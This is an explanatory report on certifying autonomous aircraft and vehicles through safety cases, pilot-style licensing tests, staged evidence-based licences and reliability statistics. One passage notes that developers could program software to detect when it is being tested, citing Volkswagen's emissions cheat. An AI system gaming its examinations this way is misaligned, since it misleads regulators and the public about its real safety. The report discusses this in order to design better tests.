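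The assessors need broader knowledge too. A reviewer using DO-178C can compare a project with dozens of earlier ones. The landing drone's reviewer has to judge gliding tests, image statistics and the habits of farmers, and notice that the safety case omits winter. Guidance has improved since 2008. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a York method for this work, and version 1.1 was published in July 2026.

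### UL 4600 and what authorities accept

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, applies the safety case to autonomous products, chiefly self-driving cars. It defines a safety case in nearly the same words as Defence Standard 00-56. It sets no acceptable accident rate but lists topics that the case has to address, so it combines a goal with a checklist.

UL 4600 also ties the case to experience in service. It attaches safety performance indicators to parts of the argument, as *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains. The drone company could have people review the fields its software selects on routine flights, when the engine is running normally. If they found that the network had missed more than one person in 1,000, the sub-claim would be false and the company would have to revise the case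 before anyone was hurt. Some researchers would go further and use a case of this kind to decide what a system is licensed to do.

British military authorities were open to such arguments in 2025 and 2026. The latest edition of Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, is the eighth, from October 2023. In a notice on machine learning in certified military aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) asks the applicant to raise a review item and get its agreement. It offers a York method for assuring machine learning and EASA's plans for AI as guidance. An applicant can therefore present the argument but has no assurance that the authority will accept it.

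Bain (2025), an official of the UK Naval Authority, says in *The UK Naval Authority Glidepath to Certified IMO Degree 4 Autonomy* that goal-based thinking allows staged certification of uncrewed vessels under remote control, on the way to fully autonomous ones. Bain also tells developers not to fear regulatory barriers. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) describes how to develop a safety case for a robot on a British nuclear site, but its example AI robot is hypothetical.

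Civil aviation authorities allow alternatives to DO-178C, so a manufacturer could propose a safety case as its means of compliance. It is not clear from the public record whether, by late 2026, any authority had used a safety case to approve software that makes a pilot's decisions.

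## Testing software on what pilots are tested on

Authorities approve new pilots on the basis of training, examinations and supervision. They do this without a safety case, a complete specification of good flying, or any way of inspecting how a pilot thinks. Some engineers have proposed examining software in a similar way when it takes over a pilot's decisions. The requirements for a pilot's licence at least show what authorities have thought worth testing.

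### What a licence requires

In the United States, the FAA licenses private pilots from the age of 17. An applicant needs at least 40 hours of flying, including 20 with an instructor and 10 alone, and normally a medical certificate. The applicant then takes a multiple-choice knowledge test and a practical test, in which an examiner asks questions on the ground and then watches the applicant fly, navigate and deal with simulated emergencies.

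Pilots need more experience for more responsible work. A commercial licence normally requires 250 flight hours, and an airline captain normally needs 1,500 and must be at least 23. Pilots also earn ratings, such as an instrument rating for flying in cloud and a type rating for each type of jet.

A pilot's licence does not expire, but pilots lose the right to use it if they don't keep up their skills. Private pilots fly a review with an instructor every two years, and airline captains typically have a check or simulator training every six months. The FAA can re-examine a pilot whose competence it doubts and can suspend or revoke the licence.

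The US Navy relies more openly on judgement. Costello and Xu describe how a helicopter pilot joins a squadron for about three years, completes a syllabus, builds up flying hours and passes an oral board. The pilot then qualifies as an aircraft commander only if the commanding officer trusts them to cope when things go wrong.

An examination is therefore only part of the evidence. By the time an examiner meets a student pilot, an instructor has watched that student for many hours. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 18* (2026) says that in professions generally, final approval depends on all the necessary credentials, including completed training.

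The examination also depends on assumptions about people that nobody checks.

| What the authority checks | How it checks | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Eyesight and health | Medical examination | Someone who can read small letters on a chart can also spot a glider |
| Knowledge of rules and weather | Written and oral questions | Someone who can explain a rule will usually recognise when it applies |
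| Flying skill | Practical test | Someone who lands well on one runway can land on similar ones |
| Judgement | The examiner's scenarios, the instructor's opinion and a minimum age | The pilot wants to live, does not want to hurt anyone, and will notice when something is badly wrong |

Fisher and colleagues give further examples of such assumptions. Pilots know that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts. They can tell that a noise is bad even if they have never heard it before. They would notice if a wing came off, so no rule requires them to keep checking that both wings are attached. In one real case, an engine exploded and set off many alerts that seemed unrelated. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. A program that dealt with each alert separately might never have found the common cause.

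### Four steps from a licence to requirements

Fisher and colleagues turn these observations into a process for writing requirements. They start with the licence and then look for what it leaves out.

1. **The licence.** Engineers list what it tests and choose a suitable test of each item for software. They can test physical skills in simulation. For knowledge, they need scenarios in which the software has to use what it knows, because a program could store the whole rule book without being able to apply it.
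2. **Unexamined human abilities.** Engineers list the common sense, experience and values that the task requires but no examiner tests.
3. **Rules and justified exceptions.** Engineers collect the relevant laws, rank them, and decide when the software may break one. For example, a failing drone should warn air traffic control and cross a forbidden boundary over empty land if the alternative is to crash in a town.
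4. **The interface.** A cockpit assumes that its user has hands, human reaction times and human weaknesses. Engineers can let the software use the existing controls, add new connections for it, or replace the interface completely.

Some items on the list do not apply. An autopilot that works only in cruise does not need to be able to land, and software does not need to be tested for personality traits such as a big ego.

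If the software represents its priorities explicitly, as the Executive in the Liverpool studies represented its plans, engineers may be able to prove that it follows those priorities. Otherwise, they have to put the software in difficult situations and see what it does.

### Diverting around a storm

Fisher and colleagues do not work through a weather diversion, but their steps suit one well. Suppose an uncrewed cargo aircraft is 60 minutes from its destination, with 100 minutes of fuel, when the forecast there changes to thunderstorms. Another airport is 20 minutes behind it, and the company wants 30 minutes of fuel left at every landing. (The numbers are invented, and there is no wind.)

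The first step is easy because the FAA's practical test for private pilots already includes a diversion. The applicant has to choose a suitable airport and estimate the heading, arrival time and fuel. Software should do this better than a person. For example, it can work out that an aircraft with 70 minutes of fuel above the required reserve may continue for up to 25 minutes to see whether the forecast improves, because turning back would then take 45 minutes. Engineers could check thousands of such calculations with different winds, runways and closures.

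The second step is to ask what a pilot would do without being told. The forecast for the airport behind the aircraft may be good, but the pilot can see lightning in that direction or hear other crews asking to avoid the area. Engineers could require the software to compare the forecast with its own radar and with the paths of other aircraft, but they would still rely on somebody to think of every clue a pilot might notice.

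For the third step, American rules let the pilot in command break any general flight rule in an emergency that requires immediate action, but only as far as the emergency requires. Software needs a more exact exception. Suppose the aircraft is down to 30 minutes of fuel, and the only open airport is 20 minutes away across the closed airspace of an empty military range. The legal route around the range takes 28 minutes. If the software may enter closed airspace only when no legal route reaches an airport, it will go around and land with two minutes of fuel. A sensible pilot would call the controllers and cross. So besides ranking the rules, someone has to decide how much extra risk justifies breaking each one.

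The fourth step is to work out how the software receives weather information. Cockpit radar displays a coloured picture for pilots, and controllers give warnings by voice. The company could add a digital weather feed, but the software might still miss a warning that a controller gives only by radio.

Fisher and colleagues also want regulators to specify how much work a system must do. Otherwise, the aircraft could pass every diversion test by turning back at the first cloud or never taking off.

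### A landing checklist turned into software

Donald Costello, a US Navy commander, carried out a version of this exercise with Huan Xu at the University of Maryland. They studied how helicopter pilots choose a place to land away from any airfield or helipad. They interviewed senior officers who qualify aircraft commanders and followed several junior pilots through the process.

Navy pilots use a checklist called SWEEP, which stands for size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power. Costello and Xu turned it into eight yes-or-no checks and gave example limits for an H-60 helicopter.

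| Check | Example limit |
|---|---|
| Size | A circle 75 feet across |
| Slope | At most 5 degrees from nose to tail and 2 degrees from side to side |
| Obstructions | Nothing in the circle that would hinder a safe landing |
| Wind | A headwind of 2 to 20 knots and a crosswind below 5 knots |
| Power | A margin of 10 percent throughout the landing |
| Elevation | Below 3,000 feet |
| Way in | A safe route to a hover above the site |
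| Escape route | A safe route back to the starting point |

The software may choose any site that passes all eight checks. It keeps checking on the way down, and if a check fails, it flies the escape route and looks for another site. If fuel runs low, it returns to base. Nobody has to predict which spot it will choose on an empty football field, because any spot that passes is acceptable.

Costello and Xu wrote the conditions in the language of a theorem prover and applied them to 11 imaginary sites, one ideal and ten with one fault each. The model accepted the ideal site and rejected the other ten. Four naval commanders with the authority to qualify pilots then reviewed the protocol. All agreed that it would be sufficient for this task if its assumptions were valid.

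The protocol's logic is simple, since eight yes-or-no answers have 256 combinations and only one permits a landing, although Costello and Xu acknowledge that they did not formally verify the whole specification. The hard part is deciding whether an object would hinder a landing, which the protocol assumes the software can already do.

The translation also changed the pilots' procedure. Pilots without an escape route abandon some low-priority missions, which implies that they may accept the risk for an urgent one, but the protocol never allows that risk. Costello and Xu's wind limit, which requires two knots of headwind, even excludes their own example of an easy site, an empty football field in calm air.

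### From scripted flights to the desert

Some of these checks had already been tested in real flights. Aurora Flight Sciences had built a decision system called TALOS for the Office of Naval Research and installed it in a UH-1 helicopter, with a safety pilot on board. TALOS looked for a large enough site without steep slopes or obstacles, measured the wind and planned an escape route. Costello, Jewell and Xu later analysed the flights in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, as if the Navy were considering approving the system.

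The first six flights, in Virginia in the winter of 2017–18, followed a script. The test team placed equipment cases as obstacles and drove a golf cart into the landing site during approaches. TALOS detected the cart and flew away. It made 33 landings with no safety problems, exceeding the researchers' pass mark of 25. But it stopped searching as soon as it found an acceptable site. On one flight, the safety pilot rejected two of its choices because one was too close to a road and the other too close to people.

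The next 15 flights took place in the spring of 2018 at a Marine base in the Californian desert, where the Marines chose the landing areas. TALOS made about 46 landings, including one in dust so thick that a crew could not have seen the ground. It had more trouble with shrubs and tumbleweeds, because it treated anything taller than 11 inches as an obstacle. A pilot would have known that the rotor would blow many of these plants away. On one flight, Marines laid out sandbags to mark the landing spot, as they usually do, but TALOS treated the sandbags as an obstruction and chose another spot. On another flight, it couldn't find a site among the foliage, so the safety pilot had to land the helicopter to deliver the Marines' water.

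Senior officers who qualify aircraft commanders unanimously decided that TALOS did not meet their standard. Costello and colleagues concluded that the Navy would not have approved TALOS.

None of TALOS's decisions would have been unsafe, however. It was a technology demonstration with deliberately large safety margins, and it failed mainly because it was too cautious and missed the purpose of the mission. Smaller margins would have allowed more landings but reduced safety, so the flights do not show that software is incapable of this judgement. They do show how poorly a scripted examination can predict performance in the field. TALOS passed every scripted test of obstacle detection, but those tests used equipment cases and a golf cart. The officers who approved the protocol on paper had assumed that the software could recognise obstructions correctly, but it could not do so in the desert.

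The third part of the work concerned failing sensors. As sensors degrade, the software eventually lacks the information about its surroundings that it needs for a sound decision. Costello (2020), in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, used simulation to demonstrate an objective measure of whether that information is still good enough. Such a measure could be used to determine when an aircraft should stop relying on its own decisions. It would not have helped with the sandbags, because the sensors detected them well.

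### Examining performance instead of the brain

Costello and Xu divided the pilot's task into parts, whereas a driving examiner watches the whole performance. Martin (2018), in *When Will Autonomous Vehicles be Safe Enough?*, interviewed Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot who wants to adapt human licensing examinations to autonomous systems. Cummings argues that authorities should certify these systems by their performance in agreed tests and need not examine every part of the software, just as they don't inspect a new driver's brain "cell by cell". Her proposals include a vision test and a graduated licence like those that restrict new drivers.

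Testing software on what pilots are tested on would avoid the problem of tracing a neural network's behaviour to written requirements, and would allow a fair comparison between products. The University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* reports a similar argument from Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle, who point out that manufacturers use different sensors, maps and algorithms, so their cars will vary in ability, as human drivers do.

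Henry Liu, who runs the university's Mcity test centre, has developed the idea furthest. Transport Topics' *Expert Proposes Driver's Test for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that in October 2024 he called for a national test of basic skills, such as turning left without a green arrow and giving way to a small pedestrian. Liu acknowledged that no test could prevent every crash, but thought this one would keep poor systems off the road.

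Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, described a "Driver Licensing Test" of 14 scenarios. They based the difficulty on human driving. For a car that cuts in, for example, they took 11,701 real cases and calculated how hard the following car would have to brake. They compared this with how hard people brake and left out cases that the human drivers couldn't have handled. The software drives each case three times, and a single collision fails the whole test.

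A fixed list of scenarios can't reveal dangers that nobody put on it, so the researchers run a second test in simulated traffic. Some of the simulated drivers behave dangerously more often than real drivers do, and the researchers correct for this when they estimate the crash rate.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported how Autoware, an open-source driving system, performed on the two tests. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 parts of the first test, which they renamed the "Behavioral Competency Test". In the second, its estimated crash rate was about 1,000 times that of human drivers. The tests also showed that it stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then corrected. These results do not apply to commercial robotaxis, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may perform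 better.

### What a pass would prove

A driving examiner sees a tiny sample of the situations a driver will meet. The sample is informative because people's skills are correlated. Someone who stops for a pedestrian at a crossing will almost certainly stop for one elsewhere.

Autoware did not have this bundle of skills. It hit nobody in 50 test cases with a pedestrian at a crossing, so an examiner who tested it only at crossings would have passed it. But in 33 cases with a pedestrian crossing elsewhere, it had a collision about 79 percent of the time. Some of these cases may have been harder, but a human driver with a perfect record at crossings would not do so badly.

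Cummings's vision test has the same problem. An eye chart works because human eyes and brains are much alike, so people who can read small letters can usually see small aircraft. A neural network that processes camera images could read every letter and still miss a glider, because the two tasks may depend on different training data. Examiners would have to show it gliders, in haze and against snow, because they could rely much less on one result to predict another.

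Training also doesn't carry over to new conditions in software the way it does in people. Fortune (2015) reported Sivak and Schoettle's argument that practice in good conditions might make a teenager drive better in bad ones, but would not do the same for a driverless car. Fortune added that machine learning could change this. Even if it does, the manufacturer has to show how far the learning carries over, because examiners don't have the century of experience with software that they have with people.

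Software's memory causes a second difficulty. According to Fisher and colleagues, written examinations work because people can't remember everything and have to reason about the subject. Software can store every published question, and its developers can tune it to a known test route or program it to detect when it is being tested. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them.

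Fresh scenarios are a good way to prevent memorising. Liu's simulated traffic reacts to the car under test, so no developer can learn a fixed sequence. A simulator can also test software for far longer than any person could endure. But it contains only the kinds of objects and behaviour its designers included, so a desert simulator without sandbags would not have revealed TALOS's mistake.

Missing common sense is harder to deal with, because an examiner has no list of things to test. Authorities can reduce the problem by licensing software for narrower tasks and places than they license human pilots for. A drone that only inspects pipelines across empty land needs less common sense than one that carries passengers over a city.

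Using identical copies of a program can make an examination more useful or more dangerous. If 1,000 aircraft carry the same frozen program, one very thorough examination covers them all, whereas pilots must each be examined separately. Vertical's *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* adds that once engineers fix a mistake, the software won't make it again, while every pilot has to learn the lesson individually.

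Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a candidate who passes will misjudge a rare kind of storm. About ten of 1,000 pilots with independent weaknesses will misjudge it, whereas 1,000 copies of one program will either all misjudge it or all get it right. The average number of failures is the same, but if the program has the weakness, every aircraft near the storm will make the same mistake at the same time, with no other crew to question it. Examiners should therefore demand much more from a program than from one pilot.

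A driving test is better at showing that software is incompetent than at proving it competent. Autoware's failures were good reason to keep it off public roads, but a pass would have needed support from other evidence about how the system works and where its training data came from. Xu expects certification to move away from written tests and supervised hours towards taking a complex system apart and testing it. The desert flights suggest that authorities should also observe the whole system in operation, because its problems with tumbleweeds and sandbags appeared only during those flights.

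### Trust

Examinations may also build trust. In *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (*Science Robotics*, March 2026), Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues argued that familiar licensing routines may do this better than technical checklists.

This is plausible, because few passengers could judge a report on structural coverage, but anyone can understand that a car failed to give way to a child. Public trust is also low and needs building. Liu and colleagues cite a survey in which only 13 percent of American drivers trusted riding in an autonomous vehicle.

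A driving test for cars may earn more trust than it deserves, because people who hear that a car has passed will probably assume it has the abilities of a human who passed, including those nobody tested. IAA Mobility's *Autonomous Driver Licence* (2025), a plan for that year's motor show in Munich, shows how easily the licence can become a ceremony. The inspection company DEKRA would test the cars, and the organisers would then hold a "symbolic, PR-accompanied" handover of licences. The cars still needed ordinary approval for the road and a safety driver. A licence meant to inform the public should state what the examiners tested, in which conditions, and what they did not test.

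### Who would hold the licence

A pilot's licence certifies competence and identifies someone who can lose a career by flying badly. Software can be competent but has no career to lose, so certifying competence and identifying who is accountable probably have to be separated.

The record of competence would best apply to a particular version of the software, together with the sensors and aircraft used in the examination. It would resemble a pilot's type rating. In some cases, the record would also have to cover a person. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) suggests that an authority might certify only certain combinations of human and system that have proved dependable together.

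Responsibility would have to fall on a company or a person. California's traffic police could stop a driverless taxi but had nobody to ticket, because state law required a licensed human behind the wheel. *No driver, no excuse* (newmobility.news, 2026) reported that the state decided to let police cite the manufacturer from that summer. For aircraft, the operator might share the responsibility, since it decides where and in what weather to fly.

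Revoking a pilot's licence stops one person from flying, but revoking a software version's licence would ground every aircraft that uses it. The authority would come under heavy pressure not to act on a single incident.

Software updates make it unclear when a system needs to be examined again. A pilot's abilities usually change slowly enough for a check every six months or two years, but an update can change a whole fleet overnight. Repeating the full examination after each small correction would discourage companies from fixing mistakes. They could repeat the simulated tests automatically and save the flight tests for larger changes, but somebody would have to decide which changes are small.

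A licence is even harder to assign to software that keeps learning. Each copy would develop its own learned state, so one examination would no longer cover all 1,000 aircraft. The authority would have to examine each aircraft's software separately, as it does pilots.

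## Licences that widen as evidence accumulates

Pilots gain their privileges gradually. Some proposals for licensing software copy this and put less weight on the examination. Under these proposals, the authority lets a system do a few tasks in easy conditions, collects evidence from that work, and then decides whether to allow more.

### A pedigree for an algorithm

The Institute for Defense Analyses studied this idea for the US Air Force Research Laboratory in early 2016, in a project called "Pedigree-Based Training and Licensure of Autonomous Systems". A pedigree here is a documented history of training and performance, like the record that gives a commanding officer reason to trust a pilot. One aim was to identify what a comparable record for a learning algorithm would need to include, according to *Autonomy Test & Evaluation Verification & Validation (ATEVV) Challenge Area* (Young, 2016),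 a set of Defense Department slides.

Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) proposed "evidence-based licensure" in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*. They start from the driver's licence, which lets its holder drive some vehicles on public roads but not a bus. A software licence would likewise list the permitted missions and environments and how people will operate the system. It would indicate enough confidence for the intended purpose, rather than proof beyond all doubt.

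### From light wind to general use

The scheme is based on dependability claims, such as "the system will not crash into obstacles". As in a safety case, each claim needs evidence and an argument, but the claims cover security, reliability and mission success as well as safety. Broad claims depend on narrower ones. For example, to avoid obstacles, a drone must be able to detect buildings in flight.

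Tate and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route to a target. In their example, testing shows that strong wind is the drone's main problem. Wind pushes it off its path and spoils its estimates of its own speed, so it may hit trees, buildings or utility poles. The authority could first license the drone for light wind over flat ground. The next licences would allow either stronger wind or ground with obstacles, but not both, and the last would allow general use.

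The combination of valleys and strong wind needs its own evidence. Suppose the drone stays within 2 metres of its path in light wind and within 12 metres in strong wind, and the trees in a valley leave it 8 metres on each side. It can fly safely through the valley on a calm day and over open fields on a windy one, but it may hit a tree in the valley on a windy day. Thousands of safe flights under the two intermediate licences would never have revealed this.

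A licence can widen because the drone has improved, or because testers have found more conditions that the existing drone handles well. The drone can enter service once its licence covers enough missions to be useful, perhaps only daytime flights in fair weather. Those flights then supply evidence for the next licence, so testing continues for as long as the drone is in use.

*How the Air Force Should Test Autonomous Vehicles Part 2* (Helms, 2019) applies the same idea to drones that accompany fighter aircraft. Helms, an Air Force test pilot, would first license a drone to take off, fly and land safely. Instructors would then teach it a wingman's job through a few simple rules, and only later let it decide when to act. Two of the rules for one type of drone are to hold where told and to stay 20 nautical miles to the side of any other aircraft. The drone can't obey both if another aircraft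 comes near its holding point, so even a short list of rules needs to be checked for conflicts, as larger programs do. Helms also warns that years of reliable behaviour in one context do not make a system predictable in another.

### An answer key, a grader and a score

Somebody has to judge whether the drone behaved well on each flight. Tate and colleagues call the means of judging a normative oracle and divide it into three parts. The drone example is again invented.

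| Part | Purpose | Example for the obstacle claim |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ("the answer key") | Defines good and bad behaviour | Stay at least 10 metres from every tree and building |
| Comparison ("the grader") | Sets the behaviour against the standard | A program compares the recorded flight path with a survey of the ground |
| Result ("the score") | Expresses how well the two agree | The shortest distance on each flight |

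The score can give engineers more information than a pass or a fail. If the shortest distance shrinks from 40 metres to 11 over a month of flights, they have good reason to investigate even though every flight passed.

An oracle can also judge decisions in hindsight. For example, it is hard to choose a good path over rough ground but easy to see that a vehicle has got stuck. Judging in hindsight suits decisions whose right answer nobody can specify beforehand, and for some of these the oracle could be a panel of experienced pilots.

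But checking outcomes after the fact catches only the problems that the oracles cover. A drone that flies low over a crowd and lands safely will pass unless an oracle mentions crowds. Tate and colleagues call for an exhaustive set of oracles derived from the users' requirements, but concede that developers seldom write requirements complete and unambiguous enough for this. Oracles therefore make the problem of unwritten requirements more manageable but don't solve it.

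### Testing the parts together

In the IDA scheme, the oracles form a model of good behaviour, which engineers use alongside a virtual test bed and real drones. The test bed runs the drone's actual code in a simulated world, where people can play the commander or the enemy.

The model of good behaviour can also stand in for parts that do not work yet. Before the camera software is ready, for instance, the test bed can give the route planner perfect reports of every obstacle. If the drone still flies too close to trees, the planner is probably at fault. If it does well until the engineers connect the real camera software, that software is the next thing to check. Errors in the test bed could mislead the engineers, though, and Tate and colleagues expect checking it to be a substantial job.

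Some oracles could fly with the drone as run-time monitors. Tate and colleagues warn that developers who build an oracle into the system need a new one to judge the result, and they give an example from the Boeing 787. Its developers built their check for misaligned packets of transponder data into the code that handles them. They set no standard for the new code and did not monitor it during testing, so they did not know how often misalignment occurred or how long the system took to recover.

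### What happened to the framework

Tate and colleagues judged in 2016 that testing methods were not yet good enough to support the use of autonomous systems that learn. Even for safety, the best-developed part of the field, they found few practical methods for combining licences for individual modules into a licence for the whole system. According to Young's slides, no further studies were planned. In a later summary, IDA added that combining all the kinds of dependability testing would be "a major cultural and organizational challenge", because the military's safety boards worked largely apart from the developers and other testers.

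The idea survived under the name "task-based certification", which the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes as a method that is gaining prominence. Testers break a mission into tasks, try each in realistic scenarios, and certify the system for limited operations, as they would a trainee. They can withhold approval for any task that the system has not shown it can do. The guidebook is advisory, and it acknowledges that judging complex decisions involves some subjectivity.

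### What a clean record proves

Widening a licence requires a judgement about how much a run of successes is worth. Suppose software fails each task with probability *p*, and the tasks are independent. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, by setting this chance to 5 percent:

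*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Record without a failure | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 tasks | 14 percent |
| 300 tasks | 1 percent |
| 3,000 tasks | 0.1 percent |
| 3 billion hours | One failure in a billion hours |

A flawless test of 20 tasks is therefore weak evidence by itself. Software that fails one task in seven would still pass it about once in 20 attempts. If the software fails one task, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 22 percent.

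The last row shows the aviation target for catastrophic failures. A billion hours without a failure, the figure engineers often quote, would give only 63 percent confidence that the software meets this target, and reaching 95 percent would take about three billion hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli used a slightly different target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, and found direct testing just as impractical. They noted that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

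Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut in which engineers fix each bug as they find it, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to below 0.1 percent after the sixth. From that trend, they calculated that the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

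A Department of Defense guidebook recommends similar growth curves for predicting when an autonomous system will be good enough. They may work for a modest target, such as one failed mission in 100. But the guidebook warns that most such models ignore changes in the environment, and widening a licence always changes the environment.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish extremely high reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites them and points out that IEC 61508 recognises the difficulty, yet highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels that can be justified scientifically as "relatively modest". A simple calculation shows why. If all failure rates seem equally likely at the start, then after *T* hours without a failure the chance of lasting another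 *t* hours is *T* / (*T* + *t*), so software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of reaching 2,000.

### Decisions that seldom arise

Software that acts rarely can be tested in much less time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system handling ten inputs a second would need about a million years of testing. If it handled one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough. They set this result aside because flight-control software acts constantly, but many of a pilot's decisions are rare.

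The survey drone with the failing engine, for example, makes a forced landing once every 2,000 flight hours, and the limit is one injury per 500 forced landings. Showing that the drone meets this limit through ordinary flying would take about three million hours without an injury. Testers could instead show it with 1,500 forced landings, most of them simulated, if none caused an injury.

This works only if the tests resemble the real landings and are independent. If the testers fly 1,500 approaches to the same field on the same calm afternoon, they learn little more than they would from a few.

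### What earlier evidence can add

Although 20 tasks prove little on their own, authorities can license pilots after a short test because the examiner also knows how earlier pilots with similar training turned out. Statisticians call such knowledge a prior and can combine it with test results.

Suppose design reviews and proofs have persuaded an authority that a drone's software is 90 percent likely to be sound, with a 10 percent chance that it contains a flaw that makes it fail one task in 50. After 20 successes, the chance of the flaw falls to about 7 percent, and after 150, to about 0.5 percent. The evidence from the reviews and proofs therefore makes a short test much more useful.

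It can also hide how little the test has contributed. If the flaw causes a failure only once in 10,000 tasks, 150 successes reduce the chance that the flaw exists from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. Almost all the authority's confidence still comes from the original judgement that the flaw was 90 percent likely to be absent.

Tate and colleagues list several kinds of evidence that could support that judgement, including formal proofs, the system's history in similar conditions, the developer's record, and successful earlier uses of the same modules. All are relevant, but nobody has a tested method for turning them into a number.

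### When the software changes

A safety record applies only to the software version that produced it. Suppose a company's drones make 100 flights a day and the company updates their software every 30 days, so each version makes 3,000 flights. Even if no flight fails, a version's record can show only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 flights. To show a rate below one in 10,000, the company would have to leave the software unchanged for 300 days, without fixing any faults it found in that time.

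The company can keep its existing evidence for a claim if it can show that an update does not affect that claim. New radio software, if properly separated from the rest of the system, should not affect the evidence on obstacles. Retraining the camera network is different because it may alter every weight. The company can replay old scenarios to find abilities the network has lost, but this will not reveal new mistakes in situations those scenarios do not cover.

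Software that learns in operation changes between updates, so the Department of Defense treats test results for such systems as only a snapshot. Its guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches, learns to avoid brown surfaces, and may then refuse a usable dirt road. Learning from routine work can also erase what the system had learned about rare emergencies, so a system with a long, uneventful record may have lost the abilities that matter most.

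Butler and Finelli assumed a constant failure probability in their calculations. They noted that a changing probability would require even more testing, because testers would have to estimate it separately at each point in time.

Tate and colleagues would retest learning systems at set intervals, after particular events, or both. A monitor that detected growing disagreement between the system's decisions and the oracles could trigger a recall. If the retest supported only a narrower licence, it might be possible to reset the system to its original state. In a companion volume, Tate and colleagues envisage continuous certification for most systems that keep learning.

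A change of use can matter as much as a change of software. The Department of Defense gives the example of a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Crews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. With an autonomous weapon, the software would have to make that adaptation, and testers would have to show that it worked. If requirements change during development, Tate and colleagues expect engineers to change the design and then rebuild the case for its licence.

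### Should cars have learner's licences?

Young American drivers first drive under supervision, then alone with restrictions, such as a ban on doing so at night, and finally with a full licence. Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, doubt that this staged approach makes sense for self-driving cars.

They object that the stages exist to let people learn. Practice makes steering and braking automatic, which frees a young driver's attention, but driving by day will not make a car's sensors work better in the dark.

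The objection is sound if an early stage is meant to train the car, but in evidence-based licensure its purpose is to inform the authority. A million miles by day may leave the software unchanged, but the authority will know much more about how it drives by day. Sivak and Schoettle's argument still limits what the authority can infer, since those miles are little evidence of how the software drives in snow or darkness.

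They accept staged licences where a manufacturer chooses to limit its cars. For example, a car could get a provisional licence that excludes driving at night or in snow, and a full licence only after an upgrade and another test.

They also point out that it is unclear what counts as correct behaviour in a driving test. People routinely break small rules, for instance by joining a fast motorway at more than the speed limit, and a car that refuses to do so may be dangerous. An authority would have to decide whether the car passes by obeying the law or by breaking it sensibly.

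### Trials like those for new drugs

London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, prefer drug approval as a model. Ordinary vehicle standards test a part such as the brakes in a known setting. An autonomous car must recognise its setting before it can choose what to do, and London and Danks doubt that anyone can write a conventional performance standard for that. Similarly, doctors may not know exactly when or why a new drug works.

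The authority would approve the hardware and software together with the developer's assumptions about where the vehicle will drive and what it will meet there. London and Danks call this combination an "ensemble". Two identical trucks would need separate approvals if one carried parcels between a few depots and the other delivered to any address in a city.

| Stage | Where testing takes place | Purpose |
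|---|---|---|
| Early | Simulations and closed tracks | Find the conditions in which the vehicle fails |
| Transitional | Selected real roads, from easy to difficult, with close monitoring | Check the developer's assumptions and find situations nobody expected |
| Confirmatory | Ordinary use in the intended area, at first with trained engineers supervising | Measure reliability over a long period |

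A new regulator, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, could demand all the test data, restrict sales and order changes. Developers would have to seek a new evaluation after changing any part of the ensemble, including the area where the vehicle drives.

The comparison with drugs is weaker here because a drug keeps the same chemical formula after approval, while a car company may change its software many times a year. London and Danks do not explain how to treat small corrections. They acknowledge that their system would delay some development and might face political resistance.

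They also object on ethical grounds that other road users, unlike patients invited to join a drug trial, can't refuse to take part. London and Danks reply that some testing in public is unavoidable, so a regulator with the power to stop it is better than none.

### Waymo and the freeways

London and Danks consider a claim such as two million miles without an accident "relatively uninformative" unless the company also explains where and in what conditions the car drove. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), the company found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

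This is strong evidence about injuries because injury crashes are common enough to give a reliable rate. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180. Chance would rarely move the 180 by more than about 27, so the reduction would almost certainly be between 79 and 85 percent. The main doubts are whether the company chose a fair comparison and how well miles driven by earlier versions of the software represent the current one.

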